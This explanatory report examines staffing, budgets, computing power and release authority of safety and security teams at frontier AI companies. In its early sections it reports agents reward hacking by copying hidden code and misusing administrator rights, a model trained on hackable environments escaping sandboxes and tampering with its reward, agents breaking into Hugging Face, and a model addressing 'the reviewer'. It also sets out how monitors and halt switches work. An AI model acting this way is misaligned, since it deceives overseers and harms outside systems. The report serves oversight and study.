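# Staffing, budgets and influence of safety and security teams at frontier AI companies

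## What the safety and security teams do

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their safety teams work on the behaviour and risks of the models. Their security teams respond to intrusions and protect the company's systems, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

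Much of this work follows from a company's safety framework, a published policy on which model abilities require which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. All twelve policies include safeguards on released models, and eleven include protection of the weights. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary, and eight give conditions for halting development. Companies need staff to carry out these policies. For example, applying a threshold for help with biological weapons requires staff to measure how much help a model can give.

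Companies divide the work differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, mentions a Head of Safety Systems, a Head of Preparedness and a Chief Information Security Officer, while Anthropic refers to environment-quality, monitoring, alignment-training and security teams. This section therefore describes the work by function rather than by team name, after defining a few technical terms.

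### Training environments, sandboxes and monitors

A company first trains a model to predict a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scores well more likely. A *training environment* is a task together with its tools and automatic score. OpenAI described one in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident. An agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to the original and check whether the outputs matched.

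*Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The agent in this environment found a flaw that let it write files to the hidden library's location. This gave it access to the library's code, which it copied into its answer. The answer scored well, so training reinforced the behavior. OpenAI admits that it is hard to say which shortcuts count as reward hacking, since finding a shortcut is often what a developer wants from an agent.

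A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model under test away from other systems. For example, a model might be able to run programs on a virtual computer and install software from an internal store, but not open a web page. Many of OpenAI's research sandboxes worked roughly like this before July 2026, but the internal store turned out to provide a route out of them.

*Chain-of-thought monitoring* is automated reading of a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. This works because current models write out intermediate steps before they act. When OpenAI used it to review old training transcripts, it found an agent that had been told to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social-media site. The interface had no setting for the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser ran with full administrator rights,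 and used them to force the time change. The automatic score was positive, so anyone who saw only the score would have had no reason to look further.

### The kinds of team

Alignment researchers study whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and why it sometimes doesn't. They receive checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of a model), transcripts, and unusual cases flagged by monitors. They produce training data, reward models that score behaviour during training, and evidence about what causes misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that provides such evidence. Anthropic collected 80 real training environments that models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable, and deliberately trained a model on them. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing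 to tamper with its own reward function. None of the released models that Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations misbehaved to that degree. This is decent evidence that cheating in training can lead to recklessness later. However, Anthropic was testing its own hypothesis on its own models, another language model generated every response from the simulated tools, and the company does not claim that cheating is the only cause.

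Dangerous-capability evaluators measure what a model could do if someone misused it or it acted on its own, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computers. They receive a checkpoint and a list of thresholds. For cyber tests, they switch off the filters that block misuse, because a blocked answer would hide the ability they want to measure. Even then, OpenAI treats a result as a lower bound, since better tools or prompting may draw out more. The evaluators then pass on their findings in a report. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, already assigned a Preparedness team to run evaluations, forecast risks and report regularly to an internal Safety Advisory Group.

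Such a report can change other people's work within days. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had run the evaluations over the preceding few days and reached the conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and also during development for one at the "Critical" level. The finding therefore created immediate work for the security and monitoring staff, long before any customer had the model.

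Misuse-safeguards teams try to stop customers from using a model's capabilities to do harm. Their main tools are classifiers, small programs or models that read requests and answers and block uses such as writing malware. One kind, the activation probe, needs less computing power and inspects the model's internal activity instead of its text. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, compared two such systems. Anthropic's probes cover the request and answer together and look for weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind's cover only the request and look for cyberattacks, a harder field in which known tricks for getting round safeguards still worked more than 1 percent of the time. Before a model's release, misuse-safeguards teams report on how strong the safeguards are, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs that report when it advises leadership on whether to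 deploy. After release, these teams review flagged conversations and investigate abuse.

Quality control of training environments means finding the tasks that teach a model to cheat. Staff receive environments from the researchers who build them, scan them with automated reviewers before and during training, decide which of the flagged ones are faulty, and send those back to their owners. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments. In April, it froze all changes to its environments for about a month to rebuild the system behind them. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for various faults.

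Information-security teams protect accounts, networks, computing clusters and model weights. They encrypt the weights, require more than one person to approve access, and hire or build attackers to test the defences. They also provide the sandboxes and networks in which research staff are allowed to run models, and their restrictions often inconvenience those staff. Anthropic, for instance, set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

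Detection and response staff receive alerts, which may come from monitoring software. OpenAI also lists employees, users, regulators and the press as channels. A person first triages each alert by deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and who must act. Responders then contain the problem, look for its cause and pass repairs to the team that owns the broken part. Their findings go into any legally required report to an authority.

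### One model from training to release

While a new model is in pretraining, the security team guards the data and the growing set of weights, and alignment researchers may already add examples of good conduct to the training text. Reinforcement learning involves many more people. Environment reviewers check the tasks, alignment researchers adjust the rewards, and monitors read what the model does. All of them need the research staff who wrote the tasks to fix what is broken and to explain what each task was for, because without that explanation an outsider often cannot tell a clever solution from a cheat. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The proposal is based on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in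 other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls it an aspiration so far.

Capability evaluators can begin testing checkpoints during training, but they need much more than the model. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may receive: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation, and conversations with the researchers and engineers responsible. Those conversations take time from staff who are trying to finish the model.

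Next the company's employees start to use the model, often well before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats this as a separate stage between research and external release. The distinction makes sense because a model in a sandbox can reach very little. Once employees use it for work, they can give it access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same document. Safety then depends less on containment and more on alignment and live monitoring.

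Internal use also reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built for very long tasks. Limited use by staff produced new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. During internal use, safety teams rely on other staff to report odd behaviour and to stop using a useful tool when asked.

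Before release, evaluators and safeguards staff finish their reports, an advisory committee makes its recommendation, and leadership decides. Product engineers also affect how safely a released model behaves, because they write the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) and the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during a cyber evaluation. The company reports that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the ordinary ChatGPT harness and system prompt. If that figure is even roughly right, product staff supply a substantial part of a released model's good behaviour, and the research version of the same model lacks that part.

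### Why safety and security work began to overlap

The division of labour used to be fairly clear. Safety staff dealt with harm a model might do to its users or help them do, and security staff dealt with people breaking in. In May 2026, OpenAI still had separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents.

Models under test are becoming able to attack the systems around them, and the tests give them opportunities to do so. Cyber evaluations run with safeguards off, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the models may not yet have completed their safety training. Anthropic adds that such evaluations favour persistence and inventive ways round obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour will eventually appear. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left their sandbox during a cyber evaluation and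 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic now counts its own models "hacking out of Anthropic systems" among the risks its security staff must plan for, along with the theft of model weights.

Security engineers and alignment researchers notice different things in an event of this kind. A security engineer sees a machine in the research cluster scanning its neighbours, and knows how to disconnect it and which passwords to cancel, but can't tell from the network log why the scanning started. An alignment researcher can read the agent's reasoning and find, for example, that the task depended on a missing file, that the agent went looking for it elsewhere, and that other runs of the same task will probably do the same. But the researcher may not know that a password the agent picked up along the way gives access to the whole cluster.

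OpenAI reached a similar view after July. It wrote that such behaviour does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and promised to specify which teams must join a response and who may pause an activity or isolate a system. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how its automated monitoring also uses separate AI agents as security and alignment investigators. The security investigators look for events that may need immediate intervention, such as an escape from a sandbox.

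### People, computing power, time and authority

What these teams can do depends on four resources: people, money and computing power, time before a deadline, and the authority to stop something. A company can give a team plenty of one and too little of another.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's monitors use about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity they watch. A person must then judge some of the alerts they produce. Anthropic's automated review covered all its training environments, but a person had to rule on each one it flagged, and by spring 2026 faulty environments were arriving faster than the company could filter or fix them. Anthropic does not say whether it lacked reviewers, better software or both. It does say that some reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, a problem that hiring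 more reviewers would not have fixed by itself.

Even a large evaluation team with plenty of computing power will struggle to finish testing if it gets the final checkpoint a few days before a fixed release date. Adding staff at that point is of limited help, because new people need to learn the system and some tests can't start until the results of others are in.

Authority can partly make up for a lack of people. When Anthropic froze its training environments in April, changes stopped coming in and staff could work on the ones already there. But teams also need tools to use that authority. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams together, and those teams should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company was then still building tools to halt evaluations quickly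 across all its systems. By November it had a central switch called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's Russian-language news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Every task in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety justification, which adds writing and reviewing to the staff's work.

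OpenAI expects models to do most security work before long, including defence against other models. Security teams would then need more computing power in place of some staff, and it would be unclear who decides when the models disagree.

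## How many people, how much money and how much computing power the teams have

The best-known count of safety staff comes from Bloomberg technology columnist Parmy Olson. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, published in March, Olson (2026) counted 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up about 3.4 percent of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

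The companies had declined to give Olson any staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of the column, that work included aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from sending users into psychosis. Glass.ai also considered people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

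This method can undercount or overcount. A search of public profiles misses employees who don't describe their work online, and Olson acknowledges that the count probably leaves some people out. But the 373 may also include people who are not among the 11,000 employees, because bug-bounty participants are usually outsiders and fellows may not be on the permanent payroll. Olson does not break the total down by type of work, so it is hard for others to correct.

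OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again gave no figures of their own. xAI did not reply. Anthropic's objection was the most specific. It said Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff "materially understates" how many of its people reduce AI risks as their day job, because safety is part of all its key teams. The objection has some merit, since the engineers who build training environments and product harnesses affect how safely a model behaves, and few of them would have "safety" in their job title. But Anthropic knows what its employees do and could have resolved the question by giving its own count.

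### How the share changes with the definition

A volunteer estimate of the AI safety field from September 2025 used a much narrower definition. For the AI companies, it was meant to include only teams working full time on technical safety research or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It listed 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and had no entry for xAI. The total of 85 is 0.8 percent of Olson's figure of 11,000 employees.

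The estimator based the company figures partly on published research, so they would leave out people who run evaluations or investigate abuse without publishing. The figure for OpenAI looks especially low. Goldman (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that "many dozens" of OpenAI employees still worked on AI safety after a series of departures in May 2024.

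A broader definition raises the share, but the companies didn't give Olson the numbers needed to calculate by how much. The table below therefore uses hypothetical additions to her count. It assumes that Glass.ai missed 300 security staff and 200 people working on misuse safeguards across the four companies. For part-time work, it assumes that every other employee spends one working day a month on safety.

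| Who counts as safety staff | Full-time equivalents | All employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research teams only (2025 estimate, without xAI) | 85 | 11,000 | 0.8% |
| Olson's count | 373 | 11,000 | 3.4% |
| Olson's count plus 200 misuse-safeguards staff (assumed) | 573 | 11,000 | 5.2% |
| Olson's count plus 300 security staff (assumed) | 673 | 11,000 | 6.1% |
| Olson's count plus one day a month from everyone else (assumed) | 879 | 11,000 | 8.0% |
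| Olson's count plus all of these additions | 1,355 | 11,000 | 12.3% |
| Olson's count against later company sizes | 373 | 17,300 | 2.2% |

Counting the day a month that staff spend on safety adds about 500 full-time equivalents without anyone changing jobs. This is the largest single addition and more than Olson's entire count. A company that describes safety as everyone's responsibility can therefore claim a large safety effort in good faith. But those days may not add up to useful work, because people who each give one day a month can't staff an on-call rota or spend three months on one difficult experiment.

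The right definition depends on the question. The narrow count is closer to the number of people trying to work out how to control much more capable future models. It is a poor guide to who would notice a model breaking out of its sandbox outside working hours, because that work falls to security engineers and the people who run the monitors, and most interpretability researchers are not involved.

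The companies are also growing fast. Anthropic's workforce rose from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). If it grew at a constant rate, Anthropic had roughly 3,100 employees when Olson's column appeared, and the 119 safety staff whom Glass.ai found were 3.8 percent of them. By September, 119 would be 2.2 percent of the workforce, and Anthropic would have needed about 200 safety staff to keep the share constant.

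The last row of the table applies the same reasoning to the group. It combines Anthropic's 5,300 employees with about 4,000 at Google DeepMind, the figure in Olson's column, and 8,000 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is weak because it is the company's plan for the end of 2026, as relayed in a blog post, Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). The row also omits xAI's employees. Including them would lower the share further if the number of safety staff had not changed since March, but it almost certainly has. To hold the share at 3.4 percent of 17,300 employees, the companies would need nearly 590 safety staff, over 200 more than Glass.ai found.

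### How many such people exist

Companies cannot easily hire that many people from the existing safety field. The September 2025 estimate put the whole field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The technical list included 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute and 31 at METR.

The estimate mostly counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses many academics who do similar work under another name, researchers who split their time, and much of the Chinese field. It also leaves out ordinary security engineers at AI companies. In places it overcounts, because some organisations on the list do safety work with only part of their staff, and one appears twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. Several readers who commented on the estimate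 thought it was too low overall.

Even if the true number is twice as high, the field is small compared with the companies. If Anthropic wanted technical safety researchers to make up 5 percent of its September workforce, it would need 265 of them, more than 40 percent of the 620 active technical staff in the 2025 estimate. The technical field had been growing by about 21 percent a year, according to the same source, while Anthropic's workforce grew at an annual rate of about 170 percent between the end of 2024 and September 2026.

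A company that expands its safety teams at the same rate as the rest of its staff has to train people from neighbouring fields or move its own engineers onto them, as happened with 150 engineers in 2026. Either way, existing team members have less time for their own projects because they have to teach the new arrivals.

### What the companies answer when asked

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came close to producing comparable numbers. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, graded nine AI companies and sent them a survey. It asked each company to list every team focused mainly on technical safety research, with a description of the team's work and its approximate number of full-time technical staff. Companies were to count each person once, under their main team, and to distinguish immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks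 (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), from longer-term research. These instructions would have removed most of the problems with Olson's count.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was the only company to give a staff number in the survey. It reported a Safety Center with "10+" technical staff who work on immediate product safety. OpenAI named the heads of its Safety Systems and Alignment groups and listed eight "subteams and projects", including preparedness, interpretability and automating alignment. Anthropic listed alignment science, interpretability, its frontier red team (which looks for dangerous capabilities) and safeguards, and ended the list with "and more". Meta named a preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team and an AI security team. Google DeepMind returned the survey, but the published table appears to contain no answer from it to this question.

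xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not return the survey at all. This matters most for xAI, which had also ignored Olson's request. The index reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at the company and recommends that it build a substantial one. xAI fell from fourth to seventh place and received an F overall. The reviewers had no survey answers from xAI to go on, so this is weaker evidence about how many people it employs than about how little it discloses. A company with a good safety team would have had an easy way to avoid that finding, though.

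Z.ai's openness deserves only limited credit, because its overall grade was D-, far below Anthropic's C+ and OpenAI's C. Z.ai also told the institute that it has an emergency plan with a named incident commander and a duty roster covering all 168 hours of the week. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. If the roster draws only on the Safety Center, which has a little over ten people, this would take up to about 40 percent of the team's working time. That figure is only a rough illustration of the demands of round-the-clock cover on a small team, since Z.ai may well use staff from elsewhere or people on call at home.

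### What the financial filings contain

Money is in principle easier to count than people. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit in the United States before it sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so its figures deserve more trust than those in a blog post or an answer to a columnist.

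Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 55 percent of revenue, and made an operating loss of $693 million. Its operating costs were therefore about $17 billion, of which roughly $8 billion went on everything other than computing. That $8 billion includes the salaries of the safety teams, as well as those of other staff such as salespeople and lawyers. The net loss was much larger, at $80.7 billion, mainly because of a $72.4 billion accounting charge that was not cash spent on running the business.

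These figures are approximate totals that don't separate safety or security from the rest, so a share of the budget can't be calculated from them. Multiplying the total by Olson's 3.4 percent would not help, because computing makes up more than half of Anthropic's operating costs, and safety teams may use much more or much less computing power per person than other teams.

A company that wanted to publish a safety budget would have to decide which spending counts as safety. When a reviewer removes a training environment that rewards cheating, the model becomes safer and probably also better at honest programming, which customers pay for. A classifier that blocks requests for malware may run on the same chips that answer customers' other requests. One accountant might count both the reviewer's work and the classifier as safety spending, while another might count the first as research and the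 second as a cost of serving customers. Two companies doing identical work could therefore report very different safety budgets.

Some of the largest costs of safety would not appear as spending. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Much of the cost of such a delay is revenue that arrives later or goes to a competitor.

The filing suggests that Anthropic could pay for a much larger safety team. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. Employing 1,000 more safety and security specialists at $1 million each per year would cost less than 1 percent of those reserves annually.

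Anthropic has committed to spending far more on computing power than it holds in reserves. The blogger puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion, while Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives $900.9 billion for long-term purchases and leases, most of them for computing. Salaries for safety staff are small by comparison. If Anthropic's safety teams are short of people, a lack of money is unlikely to be the reason. A lack of suitable candidates or a decision to put other hires first would better explain it.

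The largest sum in OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute is an initial commitment of $25 billion by the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit. The money is for health and curing disease, and for technical solutions to "AI resilience". The Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of it within twelve months of March 2026. Some of the money supports independent testing and basic safety research, but OpenAI does not say how much goes to health and how much to AI. The commitment also does not show what the company itself spends on its safety teams.

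### The 20 percent pledge and later figures on computing power

Alignment researchers need chips to train test models and run experiments, and even a large team can get little done while it waits for them. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control future AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI made an unusually specific pledge to give the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

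Olson shortens this to 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power, which would soon have been a much larger promise. Suppose a company has secured 100 units when it makes the pledge and 1,000 units two years later. A fifth of the original amount is 20 units, or 2 percent of the later total, while a fifth of the later total is 200 units. The actual pledge was therefore likely to shrink as a share of OpenAI's computing power even if the company kept it in full.

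In May 2024, Fortune listed among OpenAI's recent troubles the news that the company had failed to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. The article gives no figure for what the team did receive, so the size of the shortfall is unclear. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said as he resigned that month that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of announcing it.

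To check the pledge, outsiders would have needed to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured in 2023, which projects counted towards the 20 percent, and how much those projects had used so far. Without those figures, the public could learn of a failure to keep the pledge only from people inside the company.

No frontier company appears to have made a comparable promise since, specifying both the share of computing power for safety research and the total from which that share is taken. The more recent figures describe current use, and they cover monitoring rather than research. Anthropic dedicates between 6 and 12 percent of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. OpenAI's monitors, as mentioned earlier, use about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity they watch.

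OpenAI's figure differs from the old pledge, though both are 20 percent. It compares the computing power the monitors need with the computing power used by the activity they monitor, so we can't work out from it alone how much of the company's computing power goes to safety. If the monitored activity took up 30 percent of a company's computing power, monitors that need a fifth as much would take up another 6 percent of the company's total. If the activity took up only 5 percent, the monitors would use 1 percent.

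Anthropic's range is similarly ambiguous. The words "depending on the task" suggest that the company compared monitoring with the computing power used for each kind of work, not with all its computing power. Multiplying the range by the $8.95 billion in the stock-market filing would therefore not give a reliable safety budget. The result would be between about $540 million and $1.1 billion for six months, but the $8.95 billion also covers computing and infrastructure for serving customers, and the range may not apply to that work at all.

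Monitoring and research also compete for the same chips. A company could spend a lot on monitors, because it can't safely run its agents without them, and still leave its alignment researchers waiting to run experiments. The Superalignment pledge was about computing power for those experiments. None of the nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams in the Future of Life Institute's survey is about computing power.

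### Whether headcount still measures capacity

The number of people in a team was never a very good measure of what it could do. Olson mentions that a core team of roughly a dozen people at Google DeepMind, a company of about 4,000, did most of its work on protein folding, which led to a Nobel Prize. She also notes that one person was the main author of Anthropic's 84-page constitution, the guidelines for how its model Claude should behave. She presents both as signs that companies put few people on work they publicise heavily, but they are also examples of a few people producing something important.

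AI agents make the problem worse. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

Mint reports from Anthropic's filing that Claude made 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic presents these numbers to investors as evidence of productivity, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. But an engineer who can have agents write and run ten experiments overnight is clearly not the same unit of labour as an engineer in 2024.

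The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026. Anthropic gave nine Claude agents, working in parallel, an open-ended AI safety problem. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, shared their findings on a common forum and tried again. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap between a starting result and a better reference result. Two human researchers who worked on the problem for a week closed 23 percent.

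The agents worked for over 800 hours in total, or about 89 hours each, while two people working 40-hour weeks would have worked 80 hours together. The humans closed more of the gap per hour, but that comparison is unfair to the agents because the last part of a gap is often the hardest to close. Cost is probably a fairer basis for comparison. The agents used roughly $18,000 of computing power. Two researchers who each cost $500,000 a year would cost about $19,000 for a week, before any computing power for their experiments. On that assumption, Anthropic got about four times the result for similar money.

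This is only one problem, though, and Anthropic chose it and tested its own model on it. The problem also had a numerical score, so the agents could tell whether each attempt had worked. Much safety work has no such score. When a monitor flags a suspicious transcript, for example, a person has to decide whether the model was cheating or had found a clever solution. Agents may therefore multiply the output of some safety staff many times over but help others little.

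Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 80 spent writing code and running experiments and 20 spent choosing the question and checking the results. If agents do the 80-hour part ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours, about 3.6 times faster. Even if agents did their part instantly, the 20 hours of human judgement would remain, so the project could be at most five times faster. Human judgement then limits the speed of the work, so the number of people who can provide it matters as much as before.

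Agents also create work for safety teams. Scripps News reports that roughly 30,000 agents do research and engineering inside Anthropic at any given time. That is about 250 agents for each of the 119 safety staff in Olson's count. The two figures are six months apart and the 119 is probably too low, but even five times as many safety staff would mean 50 agents per person. No one can read that much activity, so the company depends on automated monitors, and its staff see mainly what the monitors flag.

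Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures that suit this situation better than headcount. These include the capital share of research spending (the part spent on things such as computing power instead of wages) and how researchers divide their time. They also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, and whether human oversight can keep pace. If agents make everyone at a company four times as productive, the safety teams are no better off relative to the models they have to check. If agents help most with tasks that can be scored automatically, and capability research has more of those, the safety teams could fall behind even as their headcount and share of staff rise.

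## Who can delay a release, and what reorganisations have changed

The chief executive normally decides whether to delay a release over a serious safety problem at OpenAI, and makes that decision with one other officer at Anthropic. Safety staff supply the evidence and argue for a course of action. Each company's board can also intervene, under conditions that differ between the two.

People with a right to advise can give an assessment to whoever decides. A right to delay is stronger, because the people who hold it can make a release wait until they are satisfied. A right to stop lets its holders cancel a release or halt a model's development, even if the executives want to go ahead. Staff may have such a right over an experiment but not over a product. For example, OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms lets its on-call teams pause an activity but not postpone a launch.

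### The chain of decision at OpenAI and Anthropic

The table follows the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Evaluation and safeguards staff, in two reports | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff, and usually trusted outsiders, who comment on the draft |
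| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else can block the decision | Board of directors | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, in one special case |
| What the board sees | Briefings, and any reports it requests | The Risk Report, staff feedback and the decision, normally after approval |

At OpenAI, one report covers what the model can do, and another lists the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, can recommend release, ask for more testing or propose stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI's framework rules out a "filibuster", so the group can't delay a launch by withholding its opinion.

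The group's one power beyond ordinary advice is to determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The framework sets rules for each threshold, and at the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Leadership could still overrule the group, but it would have to set aside a written finding. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some exceptions for sensitive information, so an override would be hard to hide inside the company.

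In September 2024, Jay Peters of The Verge reported that OpenAI was turning its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee with authority to delay launches. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Its original members included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and five of his senior staff, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism. Altman's departure made the committee more independent of the person whose decisions it reviews.

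Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board can therefore stop a release, though it and the committee depend on the company's leaders for much of their information. The framework's decision rules give the Safety Advisory Group no way to appeal to the committee when a recommendation is rejected. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, but an executive who accepts a risk against advice hasn't necessarily breached it.

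OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 also makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law, and gives the board of OpenAI Ireland oversight of the largest risks for the purposes of EU law. It doesn't mention a power for the Irish board to block a release.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before external release. It wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions, whereas the 2025 framework had given the group a role in every deployment the framework covered. The newer wording could mean that leadership consults the group less, or only that there are now too many reviews for the group to attend them all. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the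 division of authority may change again.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy, including making sure it has enough resources. The officer and the chief executive both give final approval to a Risk Report and to the plans that depend on it. The officer therefore seems to have a right to delay a release by withholding approval, but the procedures don't say what happens if the two disagree.

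The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees meant to have no financial interest in the company, normally receive the report after the decision. But when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role, the chief executive and the officer can't approve the report alone, and the board and the trust must approve it too. Anthropic would be making such an argument if it concluded that AI models in general create a high risk of a biological attack, but that withholding its own model would barely reduce the risk because competitors sell similar ones.

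GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of an earlier version, describes the trigger more broadly, as a decision based partly on marginal risk. The difference matters because a report can easily mention competitors without relying mainly on them. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so may judge whether the officer's own approval is enough. Under the rule, executives also have a reason to argue that the risk is low in itself, since that argument doesn't need the board's approval.

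Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with every model. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but its policy doesn't require the board to approve each launch. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Their opinion can embarrass the company or influence its next decision, but it usually arrives after the executives have decided, too late to delay the current one.

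### Google DeepMind and the outside assessors

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. They recommended clearer decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. They gave the company C- for governance and accountability, compared with C for OpenAI and B for Anthropic. They relied on public material and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, so they may have missed an internal committee with that power. But if the company hadn't explained its procedures internally, an employee who wanted to challenge a launch wouldn't know which body could halt it either.

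The institute recommended that OpenAI's leadership lose its ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, which would give the group a veto. This change would work poorly on its own, because leadership would still choose the members and could replace a cautious one after a year. Members would also need longer terms, or the board would need to appoint them.

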